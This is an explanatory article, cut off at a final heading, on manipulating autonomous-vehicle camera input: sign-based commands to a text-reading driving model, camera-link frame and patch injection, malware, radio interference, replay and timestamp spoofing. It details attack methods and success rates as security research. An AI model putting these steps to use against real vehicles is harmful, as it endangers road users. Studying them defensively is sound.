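# Manipulating the camera input of autonomous vehicles: attacks on recorded and live road video, and defences

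## How does a camera picture reach the driving software, and where can it be altered?

In an autonomous vehicle, a computer does some or all of the driving. The engineering standard SAE J3016 sorts vehicles into levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the computer drives everywhere, without human help). A level 2 car has an advanced driver assistance system (ADAS), which brakes, steers or warns while a human remains responsible for driving. A robotaxi has no human driver to take over. Both kinds of vehicle rely heavily on cameras. According to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), recent Tesla models have 8 to 11 outside cameras and no LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light), while Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi has 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radars.

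A vehicle acts on its camera pictures, so an attacker who alters them may change how it drives. The attacker could erase a pedestrian from the camera stream (the sequence of frames that a camera sends to the computer), paste in a stop sign, or replay footage from a minute earlier, when the road was empty. A frame passes through several components before it reaches the driving software, and the difficulty of altering it depends mostly on where the attacker does so.

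### From light to brakes

Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) divide a camera picture's route to the driving software into four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation and the application. Their paper, *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), organises the research on camera security in autonomous vehicles.

Light from the road passes through the lens and falls on the image sensor, a chip with a grid of light-sensitive cells. The cells measure only brightness, so manufacturers cover them with colour filters. In the common Bayer pattern, each two-by-two block of cells has one red, one blue and two green filters; carmakers often use variants with clear cells. Circuits on the chip turn the measurements into numbers, usually row by row. They also correct defective pixels and reduce noise, and they may merge several exposures so that a dark underpass and a bright sky both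 keep their detail.

The camera often sends its data over a cable to a computer as a mosaic of single-colour values, before these are combined into a colour picture. The test car in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (Peri and Wool, 2024) was a Kia Niro with an added camera, which produced frames of 1936 by 1216 pixels at one byte per pixel. The camera split each frame into 263 packets of four or five pixel rows each, preceded by a packet giving the size and time and followed by one marking the end of the frame. An attacker can change a horizontal strip of the picture by replacing a few of the pixel packets.

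An image signal processor at the other end of the cable fills in the missing colours, corrects tone and lens distortion, and often crops, scales or compresses the result. Software also uses each picture to set the exposure of later ones, so control signals travel back along the same route.

The perception system then turns the sensor data into a list of objects, lanes, signs and signals. A neural network called a detector draws a box around each object and attaches a label and a confidence score. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame to calculate each object's speed and direction. A prediction module extends those movements a few seconds ahead. A planner then picks a path and a speed, and a controller converts the plan into throttle, brake and steering commands.

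In a car with several kinds of sensor, sensor fusion combines their data into one estimate of the scene. Engineers can merge the raw data (early fusion), the features that neural networks extract from them (mid fusion), or the finished detections (late fusion). Gupta and Passerone point out that this choice affects security. Early and mid fusion combine the sensors' data before any independent check, so a false camera picture can affect the shared representation. Late fusion keeps each sensor's results separate and easier to compare, but limits joint reasoning across sensors. Companies disagree about how much fusion a car needs. Waymo (2026) argues from more than 200 million miles of driving that cameras are not enough, while Tesla is betting on cameras alone, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

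Not every car uses modular software, in which a detector, a tracker and a planner run in sequence. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture, in which one learned system handles everything from camera data to driving. Such a system does not have to produce a list of objects that a defender could inspect. Waymo's *demonstrably safe ai for autonomous driving* (2025) describes an intermediate design, a large model whose first part combines camera, LiDAR and radar data over time and still outputs objects. In all of these designs, the picture must first travel from a sensor to a computer.

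Some frames also go into storage. Engineers use them to train and test later software, and investigators may use them to reconstruct a crash. Kühr and colleagues leave attacks on stored images out of their survey because the car does not use those images to drive. An edited recording can still mislead people who rely on it later, or corrupt the training data of the next model.

### Five places to change the picture

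| Place | What the attacker changes | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Objects, signs or light in front of the lens | A line of sight; no entry to the vehicle |
| Camera electronics | Signals inside the sensor and its circuits | Special equipment, often within a metre of the camera |
| Link | Data on the way from camera to computer | A tap on the cable, or control of a computer on the same in-car network |
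| Computer memory | The frame after arrival, before the detector reads it | Malicious software on the driving computer |
| Stored file | The recording | Permission, or stolen permission, to write to the storage |

Physical deception alters the scene in front of a correctly working camera, using printed patches, projected images or misleading signs. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) describes a recent case in which researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, showed written commands to a driving model that can read text. In simulation, a sign with the word "Proceed" led the model to drive through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. Yellow letters on a darker green worked, but black letters on neon green failed. Signs the team optimised with generative AI succeeded in 81.8% of the simulated driving tests. Mobileye, which makes driver assistance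 systems, replied that this would be a concern only for a car that relied solely on such a model.

The data in those frames had not been altered, so a check for tampering would have found nothing. Digital alteration leaves the road unchanged but changes the data so that they no longer match the light that entered the lens. Electromagnetic interference with the sensor, the topic of *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026), is also digital alteration, even though the attacker works from outside the camera.

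Attacks on the link between the camera and the computer have come to require less access over the years, at least in theory. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) describes an attack that uses a device attached to the camera cable. The video on that cable is unencrypted because of the volume of data and the limits on delay, so the device can reassemble frames and change them. Peri and Wool's attack needs no physical access to the car. The attacker first takes over a more exposed computer in the vehicle and from there reaches the Ethernet network that carries the video. This gives the attacker a man-in-the-middle position, which allows them to read and change data as it passes between the camera and the computer.

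They reasonably call this the easier path, because commands to the brakes travel on a separate network, which modern cars shield with filtering gateways, and a roadside trick requires placing equipment at the right spot in advance. But this assumes that the camera is on a shared network and that the camera and computer share no secret key. If the camera has a dedicated cable, there is no neighbouring computer for an attacker to break into.

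An attacker can affect the most vehicles by putting malicious software in the driving computer. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, rank this as their strongest threat because a corrupted over-the-air update could compromise a whole fleet, while a wireless break-in compromises one vehicle. They delivered their attack through a malicious update to OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system with more than 10,000 active users.

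According to the trade article *Automotive Imaging Systems*, UN Regulation 155, the international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, requires protection for imaging systems and gives manipulation of electronic hardware as an example of a vulnerability.

Which of these places should worry a carmaker most? Kühr and colleagues made the most systematic attempt at an answer. They reviewed 77 papers, 42 on security and 35 on robustness to ordinary disturbances such as bad weather, and graded the attacks by the automotive security standard ISO 21434. Each attack gets one to four points for impact and one to four for feasibility, which depends on the knowledge, equipment, closeness and expertise it demands. The product of the two, scaled, gives a risk from 1 to 5. (The printed formula rounds before it multiplies by five, which could only ever yield 1 or 5; the published scores include 2, 3 and 4, so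 the order must be a slip.)

Of the 38 attacks that Kühr and colleagues rate, 32 enter through the physical world, five through the application software, and one through the connection between camera and computer. That one, in which the attackers induced faults on the sensor's interface, got the lowest risk score because, despite its major impact, it required several pieces of custom-built equipment, a group of experts, and a distance under ten centimetres. The low score does not apply to every attack on the connection, since Peri and Wool, who published a month later, describe an attacker who needs neither the equipment nor the closeness. Kühr and colleagues' broader finding looks more reliable. They found that attacks deeper in the computer tend to do more harm and are harder to carry out, since the attacker must break in first. These figures come from the 2024 version of their paper; *The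 Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), a paper on infrared attacks against sign recognition, cites a retitled version from January 2026.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An attacker who controls the camera picture of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 50 km/h has five basic options. The attacker can hide a pedestrian, which may keep the car from braking, or add one who isn't there, which may make it brake hard with traffic behind it. The attacker can also move a pedestrian from the roadway to the kerb, or relabel an object so that the software takes a red light for a green one. The fifth option is to delay the picture. If it arrives one second late, the car is already 14 metres further on than the picture shows.

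Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones, use much the same list of errors and examine which of them persist through the rest of the software. They exclude end-to-end driving systems. In modular systems, the tracker bridges gaps between detections, which protects the car against an attack that hides an object only now and then. This also helps an attacker who invents or displaces an object, because the tracker can carry a false position or speed through frames in which the attack fails. Prediction can then increase the error, so that a phantom object at medium distance leads the software to expect a collision close by.

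The attacker's goal also has to fit the driving function under attack. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance to the car ahead, using that car's relative distance and speed. Zhou and colleagues note that a wrong label or a lower detection score for the car ahead does not necessarily make the planner accelerate, so their attack targets the distance and speed estimates.

Replaying genuine old footage as if it were current limits an attacker to scenes that a camera once recorded, but generative models can now produce new, physically consistent sensor data (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026, *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*).

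Apart from access, attackers differ in how much they know about the model. An attacker with full knowledge ("white-box") can use the model's internal parameters to calculate a perturbation, a small pixel change that makes the model err. An attacker with no knowledge ("black-box") can build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target, or query the target repeatedly and observe its scores or decisions. A "grey-box" attacker has partial knowledge. Zhou and colleagues assume full knowledge, arguing that anyone can buy or rent a car with the same software and take it apart, or read the code where it is public. Peri and Wool's attack requires almost no knowledge of the model, because their tool inserts a picture of a real stop sign, which any competent detector should recognise. The attacker must instead understand the camera's network protocol.

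### How researchers measure success

A detector gives each object a detection confidence, a number between 0 and 1, and the software discards objects below a chosen threshold. The number measures how strongly the picture matches what the network has learned, so a wrong detection can still have a high confidence. Kühr and colleagues placed a stop sign ten metres from a camera, and their detector found it with a confidence of 0.9996. When they aimed a laser rangefinder at the lens from just below the sign, the detector missed the sign and labelled a building as a train, with a confidence of 0.9923. Merging several exposures brought the sign back at 0.9895, but the detector still reported the train.

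Attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's own criterion of success, so it depends heavily on that criterion. Suppose the car at the crossing films 30 frames a second and an attacker tampers with the last 100 frames before it, a stretch of about 46 metres. If the detector's confidence in the pedestrian falls below the threshold in 90 of them, the attack success rate counted by frames is 90%. If the other ten frames are evenly spread, the tracker may keep track of the pedestrian and the car may stop in time, in which case the attack fails by any measure that counts collisions. If all ten come at the end, the car first detects the pedestrian less than five metres away, too close to stop in time.

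The example also shows why the type of test matters. In an open-loop test, researchers feed recorded or altered frames to the software and note its output, which does not affect the next frame. Peri and Wool ran a test of this kind, using an object detector on their altered video as a stand-in for the vehicle's response. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's reaction changes what its sensors record next. A car that slows down before the crossing, for instance, gets more frames of the pedestrian and more time to correct a miss.

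Even a closed-loop test can leave out safety systems that would prevent a crash. Zhou and colleagues connected OpenPilot to the driving simulator CARLA and found that the standard package had neither radar nor the usual safety mechanisms. They added a simulated driver, collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. Their attack caused a hazard in every run of four high-risk scenarios without these interventions, and succeeded in 82.6% of cases with them. The safety mechanisms stopped all of the simpler attacks run for comparison.

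## How can false images be inserted into a live camera stream?

Frame injection means putting a false frame, or part of one, into the camera stream. To do this while the vehicle is driving, an attacker must get the receiving computer to accept false data as the camera's and stop it from using the genuine picture. An attacker with access to the vehicle's network can do both by sending correctly formatted packets at the right moment. Without that access, an attacker can still disturb the camera's electronics with radio signals, but has much less control over the picture.

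### Getting into position

A car contains many small computers, called electronic control units. Some have a mobile-phone, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth connection, and a flaw in one of these can let an attacker in from outside. *Automotive Cyber Risks to Watch*, a blog post by the car-security company VicOne, describes such a break-in at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Automotive 2024. A team from the security firm Synacktiv sent a false mobile-phone signal to the modem of a Tesla Model 3, moved from there into the infotainment system, and gained control of functions such as the headlights, doors and trunk. The attack took about two minutes, though contestants prepare long in advance. At the 2026 contest, researchers demonstrated remote code execution (running their own software on a machine from a distance).

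So it is realistic to assume that an attacker can take over some computer in a car, but that may not give them access to the cameras. Peri and Wool assume the break-in and don't carry it out. They list methods that other researchers have demonstrated, such as rogue wireless access points, malicious apps on the owner's phone and flaws in a manufacturer's web portal. Their tool ran on the computer connected to the camera.

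The second route is physical contact. In *AEVisionLab*, a test bench built from BMW parts, Yeo, Garbelini and colleagues interrupted the cable between a camera and its controller and passed the data through a workstation. They point out that such a tap affects only the two devices that the cable connects, so an attacker would need four taps to reach all four cameras in their system. A compromised computer, by contrast, gives access to every link that runs into it.

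The supply chain could offer a third route, through a part or update that is already malicious when it reaches the car. VicOne lists compromised third-party components among the methods attackers now use. The malicious OpenPilot update by Zhou and colleagues is a software example, but it changed the picture in the driving computer's memory, after the picture had crossed the link. There seems to be no published demonstration of a tampered camera or other supplied part feeding false pictures to a car.

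How much a compromised computer helps an attacker depends on the car's wiring. In the BMW parts, each camera has its own Ethernet cable to a camera controller. That controller connects to a second computer, the body domain controller, which connects to the head unit with the car's screen and entertainment system. Yeo and colleagues tried to make a passenger-side camera send its video to the head unit by sending the camera a forged message from there. The attack failed because the camera controller did not forward the message. They suspect that the controller filters such messages, but they could not see inside it. In a car wired like this, breaking in through the entertainment system would not be enough to put an attacker between a camera and its controller.

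Carmakers may move more cameras onto shared vehicle networks. *Automotive system view requirements for networked video* (Gollob, 2024), a BMW presentation to an Ethernet standards group, sets a long-term aim of having cameras, displays and other raw-data sensors send their data over the main vehicle network. It lists engineers from Toyota, Hyundai, Continental and Denso among its supporters. Electronic Specifier's *Extending Ethernet to the Edge of software-defined vehicles* describes a network that includes all high-data-rate devices as the next phase, which suggests that many cameras still have separate links. A compromised computer could reach more cameras after this change, although the same article describes a standard for securing the data in transit.

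### Why not command the brakes?

An attacker who already controls a computer inside the car seems to have no need for a fake stop sign, since they could send a command to the brakes instead.

Peri and Wool's reply assumes that the attacker is a thief who wants the car or its cargo, and who therefore needs the car to stop undamaged. Even if the thief got past the gateway to the control network, they would still have to coordinate the brakes, gears and engine in moving traffic. The driver assistance system can already stop the car, and will do so if it detects a stop sign in a false image.

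The claim that control networks are better protected needs qualifying. Most cars send control messages over a network called CAN (controller area network). VicOne's *What CAN Injection Exposes in Connected Vehicles* notes that CAN has no built-in authentication and treats every message as trusted, and that researchers have manipulated steering and braking in controlled environments. *From Transients to Flips* (2025), a paper on changing single bits in CAN messages, mentions CAN's error checks, including bit monitoring and a cyclic redundancy check (a kind of checksum). But anyone can calculate a checksum, so a forged message can carry a correct one. Unless the carmaker has added authentication, an attacker who gets past the gateway meets little further resistance.

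The gateway may also be the computer the attacker takes over. Yeo and colleagues describe BMW's body domain controller as a gateway that manages the car's modules, and they cite Bluetooth flaws in it as a possible way in. An attacker who got in would be on the video's path from the camera controller to the screen, and might not need the cameras.

A small experiment supports the objection in another way. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) attacked small research vehicles that follow a track using a single camera. A neural network used each picture to predict a point on the road to steer towards. In some trials they replaced the picture with noise, a blurred version or a synthetic road image. In others they left the picture alone and overwrote the network's prediction before it reached the motor controller. Each trial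 had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack.

Overwriting the steering command changed the steering value by 0.72 on average, compared with 0.27 for false lane lines from a projector. Nguyen and colleagues rated the effect of synthetic camera frames as only "moderate", so an attacker who can reach both the camera frames and the steering command will do better to change the command. But they gave their attacker access to the whole software pipeline, and their test vehicles moved at one to two metres a second and lacked the security measures of a commercial car. Their results therefore compare the effects of the attacks but cannot show which is easier to carry out in a real car.

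Peri and Wool's reply works for the thief they describe, on a network that exposes the camera but not the brakes. It doesn't work for an attacker who wants to cause a crash and has already reached the control network, because that attacker has little reason to tamper with the camera.

### Full frames, stripes and patches

In Peri and Wool's Kia Niro, an added industrial camera sent video through an Ethernet switch to a PC running experimental driver assistance software. Neither the camera nor the software was Kia's. The camera sent uncompressed, unauthenticated video using GigE Vision, a standard for sending video and camera commands over Ethernet.

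Each packet of pixels carries its frame number and its position within the frame, which the receiver uses to assemble the picture. The standard leaves it to the receiver to check that these numbers arrive in a sensible order. Peri and Wool found that the camera maker's default software did not check them, while a toolbox for the programming environment MATLAB raised an error when it received frames from the past. Whether an attack succeeds can therefore depend on the receiving software.

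**Full-frame injection** replaces the entire picture. The tool monitors the traffic to learn how the current stream is addressed. It then sends the camera a pause command, sends a complete set of prepared packets to the driving computer, and restarts the camera. The receiver gets a well-formed frame that appears to come from the right source. In Peri and Wool's example, a photograph of a different street with a stop sign replaced the road scene, which then returned. The sign detector drew a box around the false sign. In a longer run, the tool sent the same image repeatedly, and the detector reported a stop sign during two stretches of about 50 frame numbers each.

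This is the crudest of the three attacks. The whole scene jumps when the attack starts and ends, and a still image does not change as the car moves. Peri and Wool's simple detectors caught it easily.

**Stripe injection** leaves the camera running. The tool sends false packets with the correct frame number and tries to get them to the driving computer before the genuine ones. If they arrive first, the receiver builds the false rows into an otherwise genuine frame. Because the packets carry the picture row by row, the replaced area is a band across its full width.

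Peri and Wool measured how many of the frame's 1216 rows an attacker must replace for their detector to find the false object reliably. Their picture of a stop sign needed 135 rows and their red light needed 65. That is 11% and 5% of the frame, or roughly 30 and 15 of its 263 packets. The attacker can leave the rest of the frame untouched, but the replaced rows also include the background of the inserted picture, so a strip of some other street runs across the top of the scene.

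**Patch injection** gets rid of that strip. The tool copies the same rows from the previous genuine frame, pastes only the sign into them, divides the result into packets and sends these ahead of the camera's. It replaces as many packets as a stripe would, but the visible change is little more than the sign, because the rest of the band is real scenery from one frame earlier. At the camera's usual ten frames a second, a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres between frames, and most of the scenery near the top of a road picture is far enough away to look almost the same. In the published example, the detector found a stop sign in the top right corner.

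The tool uses the previous frame because there is no time to edit the current one. Peri and Wool assume that an attacker cannot capture a frame, hold it back, change it, divide it into packets again and deliver it to the driving computer on time. This makes adding a sign easier than hiding a pedestrian, since the attacker can prepare the sign in advance and does not need to know exactly what is behind it.

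Peri and Wool did not measure the attack's effect on a car. They used MobileNetV3, a compact object detector, as a stand-in for the car's response. Its detections show that the false image reached the computer in a usable form, but not that a car would have braked.

Briefly detecting a false sign may not be enough to make a car stop. Peri and Wool calculate that stopping takes between 2.58 and 5.25 seconds and assume that the software must see the sign throughout. At 20 frames a second, the attacker would have to succeed in 52 to 105 frames in a row. They do not report how often their false packets beat the genuine ones, so the chance of such a run cannot be calculated. Even if the attacker had a 99% chance of success in each frame, independent of the others, the chance of 52 successes in a row would be only about 59%. Real driving software might well tolerate a few missed frames, which would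 help the attacker.

A real sign grows and moves outwards in the picture as the car approaches. If an inserted sign stays the same size in the same corner, a tracker that estimates distance might place it somewhere impossible or discard it. A detector that examines each frame separately cannot pick up this error. An attacker could prepare a sequence of growing signs, but would then have to match it to the car's speed.

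Peri and Wool assume that driving software follows a "safety first" principle and reacts to a confident detection by one sensor, even if the others do not confirm it. Their attack depends heavily on this assumption. They cite earlier phantom attacks as support, but did not test whether current vehicles behave this way.

Peri and Wool's larger tests evaluated a defence that varies the width of the frames, so the published rates describe the defence. When the widths happened to match, the defence had no effect and the detector usually found the injected sign. They drove the car through cities and on highways, by day and night, and injected 3,871 false full frames during recording. They added the stripes and patches to recorded frames afterwards, using 204 pictures of stop signs from a public collection. They had kept only signs that MobileNet could already recognise, which favours the attacker.

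### Production cameras on the bench

Argus, a car-security company now called PlaxidityX, had earlier replaced the live feed of a camera that carmakers install. PlaxidityX's *Hacking Automotive Ethernet Cameras* describes it as a rear-view camera in current production but does not name the brand, for legal reasons. The researchers connected the camera to a computer running two virtual machines (simulated computers). One stood in for the driver assistance computer and received the video, while the other stood in for a compromised computer on the same network.

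This camera sent a rapid series of compressed still images, each divided into packets. The researchers first ruined the picture by sending a constant stream of false end-of-image markers, which made the receiver discard most of each image. Then they tried to replace the picture with video they had recorded from the camera earlier. Sending the recording alongside the live video did not work because the two streams interfered. So they worked out the camera's stop command, switched off the live video, played the recording in its place and then switched the camera back on.

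PlaxidityX attributes the attack to two weaknesses. The receiver accepted any packet with the camera's hardware address and did not properly check the time stamps, and the camera accepted commands from any sender. The second finding is stronger because it concerns a real product. The receiver was a virtual machine that the researchers had set up, so its flaws are weak evidence about the computer in a production car. They also did not test a car, driving software or an object detector. Their camera provides video for a human driver to watch on a screen, and they acknowledge that an attack on such a camera may not be life-threatening, because the driver is also aware of the surroundings.

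Yeo and colleagues used a setup closer to a production vehicle. Their test bench contained the four surround-view cameras of a BMW 3 Series with the matching camera controller, body domain controller and head unit, and cost about $8,000. When they passed one camera's video through their workstation, which acted as a man-in-the-middle, the median delay was 0.465 milliseconds. This is much shorter than the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames a second, so the delay was not visible. No frames were lost.

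Changing the video was harder because the BMW cameras compress it. In Peri and Wool's raw video, a given packet always contains the same rows of pixels, but in a compressed image the number of bytes per row varies, so an attacker generally cannot replace a strip cleanly by swapping a few packets. Yeo and colleagues could still make some changes live by altering the tables that the receiver uses to decompress the image. They turned a colour picture grey and changed its brightness, which affected how visible the lane markings were.

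The researchers inserted a traffic cone into 250 frames of a recorded scene, then fed the result back into the bench. They had to extract each frame, decompress it, add the cone and compress it again, which took median times of 12, 47, 67 and 28 milliseconds respectively. The total of 154 milliseconds was almost five times the 33 available, so they concluded that live editing was not feasible on their platform.

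This limit should give carmakers little reassurance, because it comes from running general-purpose software on an ordinary processor, and faster hardware could remove it. An attacker can also avoid it by preparing the whole video beforehand, as the Argus researchers did. Yeo and colleagues also stopped the front camera with a forged request while the other three kept running, and delayed the rear camera's picture by three seconds. Both attacks worked every time they tried them.

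The bench had no wheels or automated driving software, so it could not show how a BMW would have reacted. The team's recordings date from 2023. No public demonstration from 2025 or 2026 appears to have put false frames into the live camera stream of a complete production vehicle, although security companies and carmakers don't publish everything they test. The 2026 experiments by Nguyen and colleagues used small research vehicles.

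Putting artificial data into driving software with the manufacturer's cooperation is fairly common. A June 2026 report by the trade publication Auto Innovations describes a test system from Vector Informatik and Solectrix that lets engineers study how driver assistance systems respond to corrupted image transmission and other faults. The missing evidence is a demonstration in which an outsider breaks into an unmodified car, inserts false images and gets the vehicle to react.

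### Disturbing the picture by radio

Electromagnetic signal injection does not require access to the network. The attacker transmits radio waves at the metal conductors between the image sensor and the processor, such as a cable or the traces on a circuit board. These conductors act as unintended antennas, so the waves create small voltages that add to the signal and corrupt the pixel data.

The attacker has to transmit at the right frequency and power. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) explains that the conductors pick up the most energy at the system's resonant frequency, and that a stronger signal is more likely to overwhelm the genuine one. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* adds that the duration of the transmission also matters. Since the resonance depends on the hardware, an attacker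 would probably have to practise on a camera of the same model.

The interference typically produces coloured strips across the picture. This happens because the rows of the Bayer pattern alternate between red-green and green-blue, and the camera sends each row as a packet. When interference destroys a packet, the following rows move up, and the processor reads green values as red and blue values as green. The colours stay wrong until another row is lost or the frame ends.

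*Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, which Liao, Yan and colleagues presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2025, examined what these strips do to driving software. They report that an earlier team had built a credit-card-sized attack device that works close to a car's camera while the car is operating. Because physical attacks are expensive to set up and the researchers wanted thousands of road pictures, they simulated the strips by swapping colour values in chosen rows.

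To check the simulation, they used 100 ordinary photographs that other researchers had rephotographed during real electromagnetic attacks at three strengths. They added the same number of simulated strips in the same places and ran a dozen object detectors on both sets. The detectors lost similar amounts of accuracy on the real and simulated pictures, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is reasonably good evidence for the simulation, but the comparison was small and could have missed a difference.

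The researchers then took 10,000 pictures from BDD100K, a public collection of driving video, and divided them at random into four groups. One group stayed clean, and the others received 1 to 6 strips (mild), 7 to 12 (moderate) or 13 to 20 (severe). Three neural networks had to find vehicles and mark the area where the car could drive.

Liao and colleagues scored vehicle detection by mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a network finds more of the vehicles and raises fewer false alarms. A detection counted as correct if the area shared by its box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. For the drivable area, they used the same ratio, averaged over the classes. The table gives the results for one network, HybridNets, in clear weather.

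| Strength of attack | Finding vehicles | Marking the drivable area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | 0.908 |
| Mild | 0.647 | 0.889 |
| Moderate | 0.439 | 0.842 |
| Severe | 0.250 | 0.790 |

The attacks impaired vehicle detection far more than the marking of the road, and the other two networks showed the same pattern. Averaged over the three networks, a severe attack reduced the vehicle score by 71% on highways and 59% on city streets. A mild attack reduced it by 22% on highways, about twice the loss in the city. Liao and colleagues suggest that cluttered streets force a network to attend to finer details, which makes it less sensitive to the strips, but they did not test this.

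The score combines results over many confidence thresholds, whereas a car uses a particular threshold and follows objects over many frames, so a 71% lower score does not mean that a car would miss 71% of the vehicles around it. Liao and colleagues tested single pictures, without a tracker or a planner. They also looked for errors that could plausibly matter on the road, and found cases in which a network marked the oncoming lane as drivable or missed much of the area in front of the car.

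A real attacker has less control over the strips than the researchers had in their simulation, where they could put a strip anywhere. The attacker can influence the number of strips through the transmission power, but would need precise timing to choose which rows they affect. Earlier experiments cited by Liao and colleagues found that strips can hide objects and make detectors report objects that aren't there. With strips, however, the attacker can only damage the picture and hope for a useful mistake, and cannot draw a stop sign as Peri and Wool did. According to *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, an attacker who knows the data protocol and can generate arbitrary waveforms could manipulate the content of the image. That would require far more skill and equipment than producing coloured strips.

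## What happens when old footage is replayed or delayed?

An attacker who replays old footage feeds the driving software unaltered frames that the camera took earlier, and the software treats them as the current view of the road. The attacker does not have to draw a stop sign or disturb the camera's electronics.

A replayed frame has none of the traces of editing that a forged picture may contain, such as a hard edge around a pasted sign. A message authentication code (a short tag, computed with a secret key, that shows whether data was changed) does not expose a replay by itself either, because the old frame still carries its valid tag. The receiver also needs evidence that the frame is current, a property called freshness.

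Even a short delay can make a car misjudge distances. Suppose a camera takes 10 frames a second and the car travels at 20 metres a second (72 km/h). If an attacker delays the picture by three frames, or 0.3 seconds, the car travels 6 metres in that time, so a parked van 30 metres ahead appears 36 metres ahead. The size of the error depends on relative speed. An oncoming car, also at 20 metres a second, appears 12 metres too far away, while a car ahead travelling at the same speed appears at the right distance until it brakes.

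### Seven seconds of old road

The Argus researchers replayed a recording to a receiver that had no driving software, but Zhou and colleagues tested how a car would respond to a replayed recording. Their main attack makes small changes to the pixels that show the car ahead, and they ran the replay experiment to check whether the changes needed to be that subtle.

In the CARLA simulator, researchers drove a car at 40 mph, starting 75 metres behind another car travelling at 35 mph. They recorded 50 seconds of video from the rear car's camera and chose seven seconds from a straight stretch of road. They then ran their four high-risk scenarios, in which a car running OpenPilot starts at 60 mph, 75 metres behind a slower car. When the OpenPilot car reached roughly the place shown in the recording, they replaced its live frames with the recorded ones.

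Every run led to a hazard, which Zhou and colleagues define as a breach of the safe following distance. But in 72.6% of runs, the car drifted into the neighbouring lane and hit nothing. It drifted because the lane lines in the recording did not quite line up with the real ones. The replay probably made the drift worse because the recorded images do not change when the car steers. Normally, a small correction changes the next image and the software stops correcting. With a replay, the car still appears off-centre however far it has steered.

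For a second version, which the researchers call the "perfect" fake video, they compared the recording with the live picture frame by frame and started the replay when the two almost matched. This time 95.1% of runs ended in a collision with the car ahead or a roadside object such as a guard rail. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might be unable to find such a match during a real drive.

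The collisions probably happened because the gap to the car ahead closed more slowly in the replayed footage than on the road. If the recording car held its speed, the gap in the footage shrank by about 16 metres in seven seconds. At the starting speeds of the scenario with the slowest car ahead, the real gap would shrink by about 78 metres in that time. OpenPilot may have slowed down before the replay began, but it was still reacting to the gap in the old footage.

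When a simulated driver intervened 2.5 seconds after the attack began, there were no collisions. This assumption is generous because 2.5 seconds is an average reaction time, so the driver would have to notice the problem at the first false frame. Someone watching the real road through the windscreen may notice nothing until the car misbehaves. Zhou and colleagues did not test the replay against automatic emergency braking, since the driver had already prevented every crash. The 95.1% figure therefore applies to a car with neither an attentive driver nor emergency braking.

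The experiment was also easier than a real attack, because the recording came from the same simulated road and camera position, with only one other vehicle to match. A real attacker has to choose footage without knowing what lane the car will be in, what the weather will be, or the positions and colours of the surrounding vehicles. Even in the "perfect" version, the first old frame differed from the last live one much more than consecutive frames normally do. An alert driver watching OpenPilot's screen could see the car ahead change position and size.

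### How DejaVu falsifies the time

An attacker can avoid most of these problems by using footage from a fraction of a second earlier in the same drive, which already shows the right lane, traffic and weather. *On the Fragility of Multimodal Perception to Temporal Misalignment in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind, called DejaVu, that makes a car combine a camera picture and a LiDAR scan from different moments.

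Each sensor message contains data and a timestamp. For an honest sensor, the claimed time on the timestamp equals the capture time, when the sensor recorded the data. Under attack, old data carries a newer timestamp:

claimed time = capture time + malicious delay

The computer that performs sensor fusion relies only on timestamps to tell when sensor data was captured. It keeps a short queue of messages from each sensor and pairs the camera frame and LiDAR scan whose timestamps are closest, if they differ by no more than a set tolerance (typically 0.1 seconds in the researchers' test network). A pair can therefore have matching timestamps but show the road at different moments.

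Shahriar and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The first is to attack the clocks. Computers on a car's Ethernet network keep a common time through a protocol in which one device, the grandmaster, sets the clock for the others. The protocol has no built-in cryptographic authentication, so an attacker can pose as the grandmaster or delay the messages that synchronise the clocks. The sensors then work normally but label their data with the wrong time. In the test network, an extra computer advertised a better clock than the others had, and the network selected it as grandmaster.

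An attacker who controls a sensor's computer can also forge its timestamps. The researchers tested this with three Raspberry Pi computers connected to an automotive Ethernet switch. One sent recorded camera pictures, one sent LiDAR scans and the third combined them. After six correctly timestamped LiDAR messages, the attacker moved the timestamps of the next eleven forward by five seconds. The scans were still current, but the third computer paired them with camera pictures from the wrong moments.

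The third route is to impersonate a sensor. Autoware, an open-source driving system, uses the messaging software ROS 2, in which one program publishes sensor data and others subscribe to it. By default, ROS 2 does not verify who is publishing. A malicious program can subscribe to a sensor's data, store it, and republish it with a new timestamp just before the next genuine message is due. If the false timestamp matches the other sensors' timestamps better than the genuine one does, the fusion software uses the old data, even though the real sensor is still working.

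All of these routes require access to the vehicle's internal network. Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues, a separate team, point out in *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks* (2025) that an attacker may not need to change any sensor data. Someone in a man-in-the-middle position can hold packets back, which leaves their authentication codes valid. An attacker without that position can slow the packets by flooding the network with traffic. Accurate timestamps would reveal either kind of delay, so if the system uses them, the attacker must also tamper with the clocks.

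### Does a late camera matter as much as a late LiDAR?

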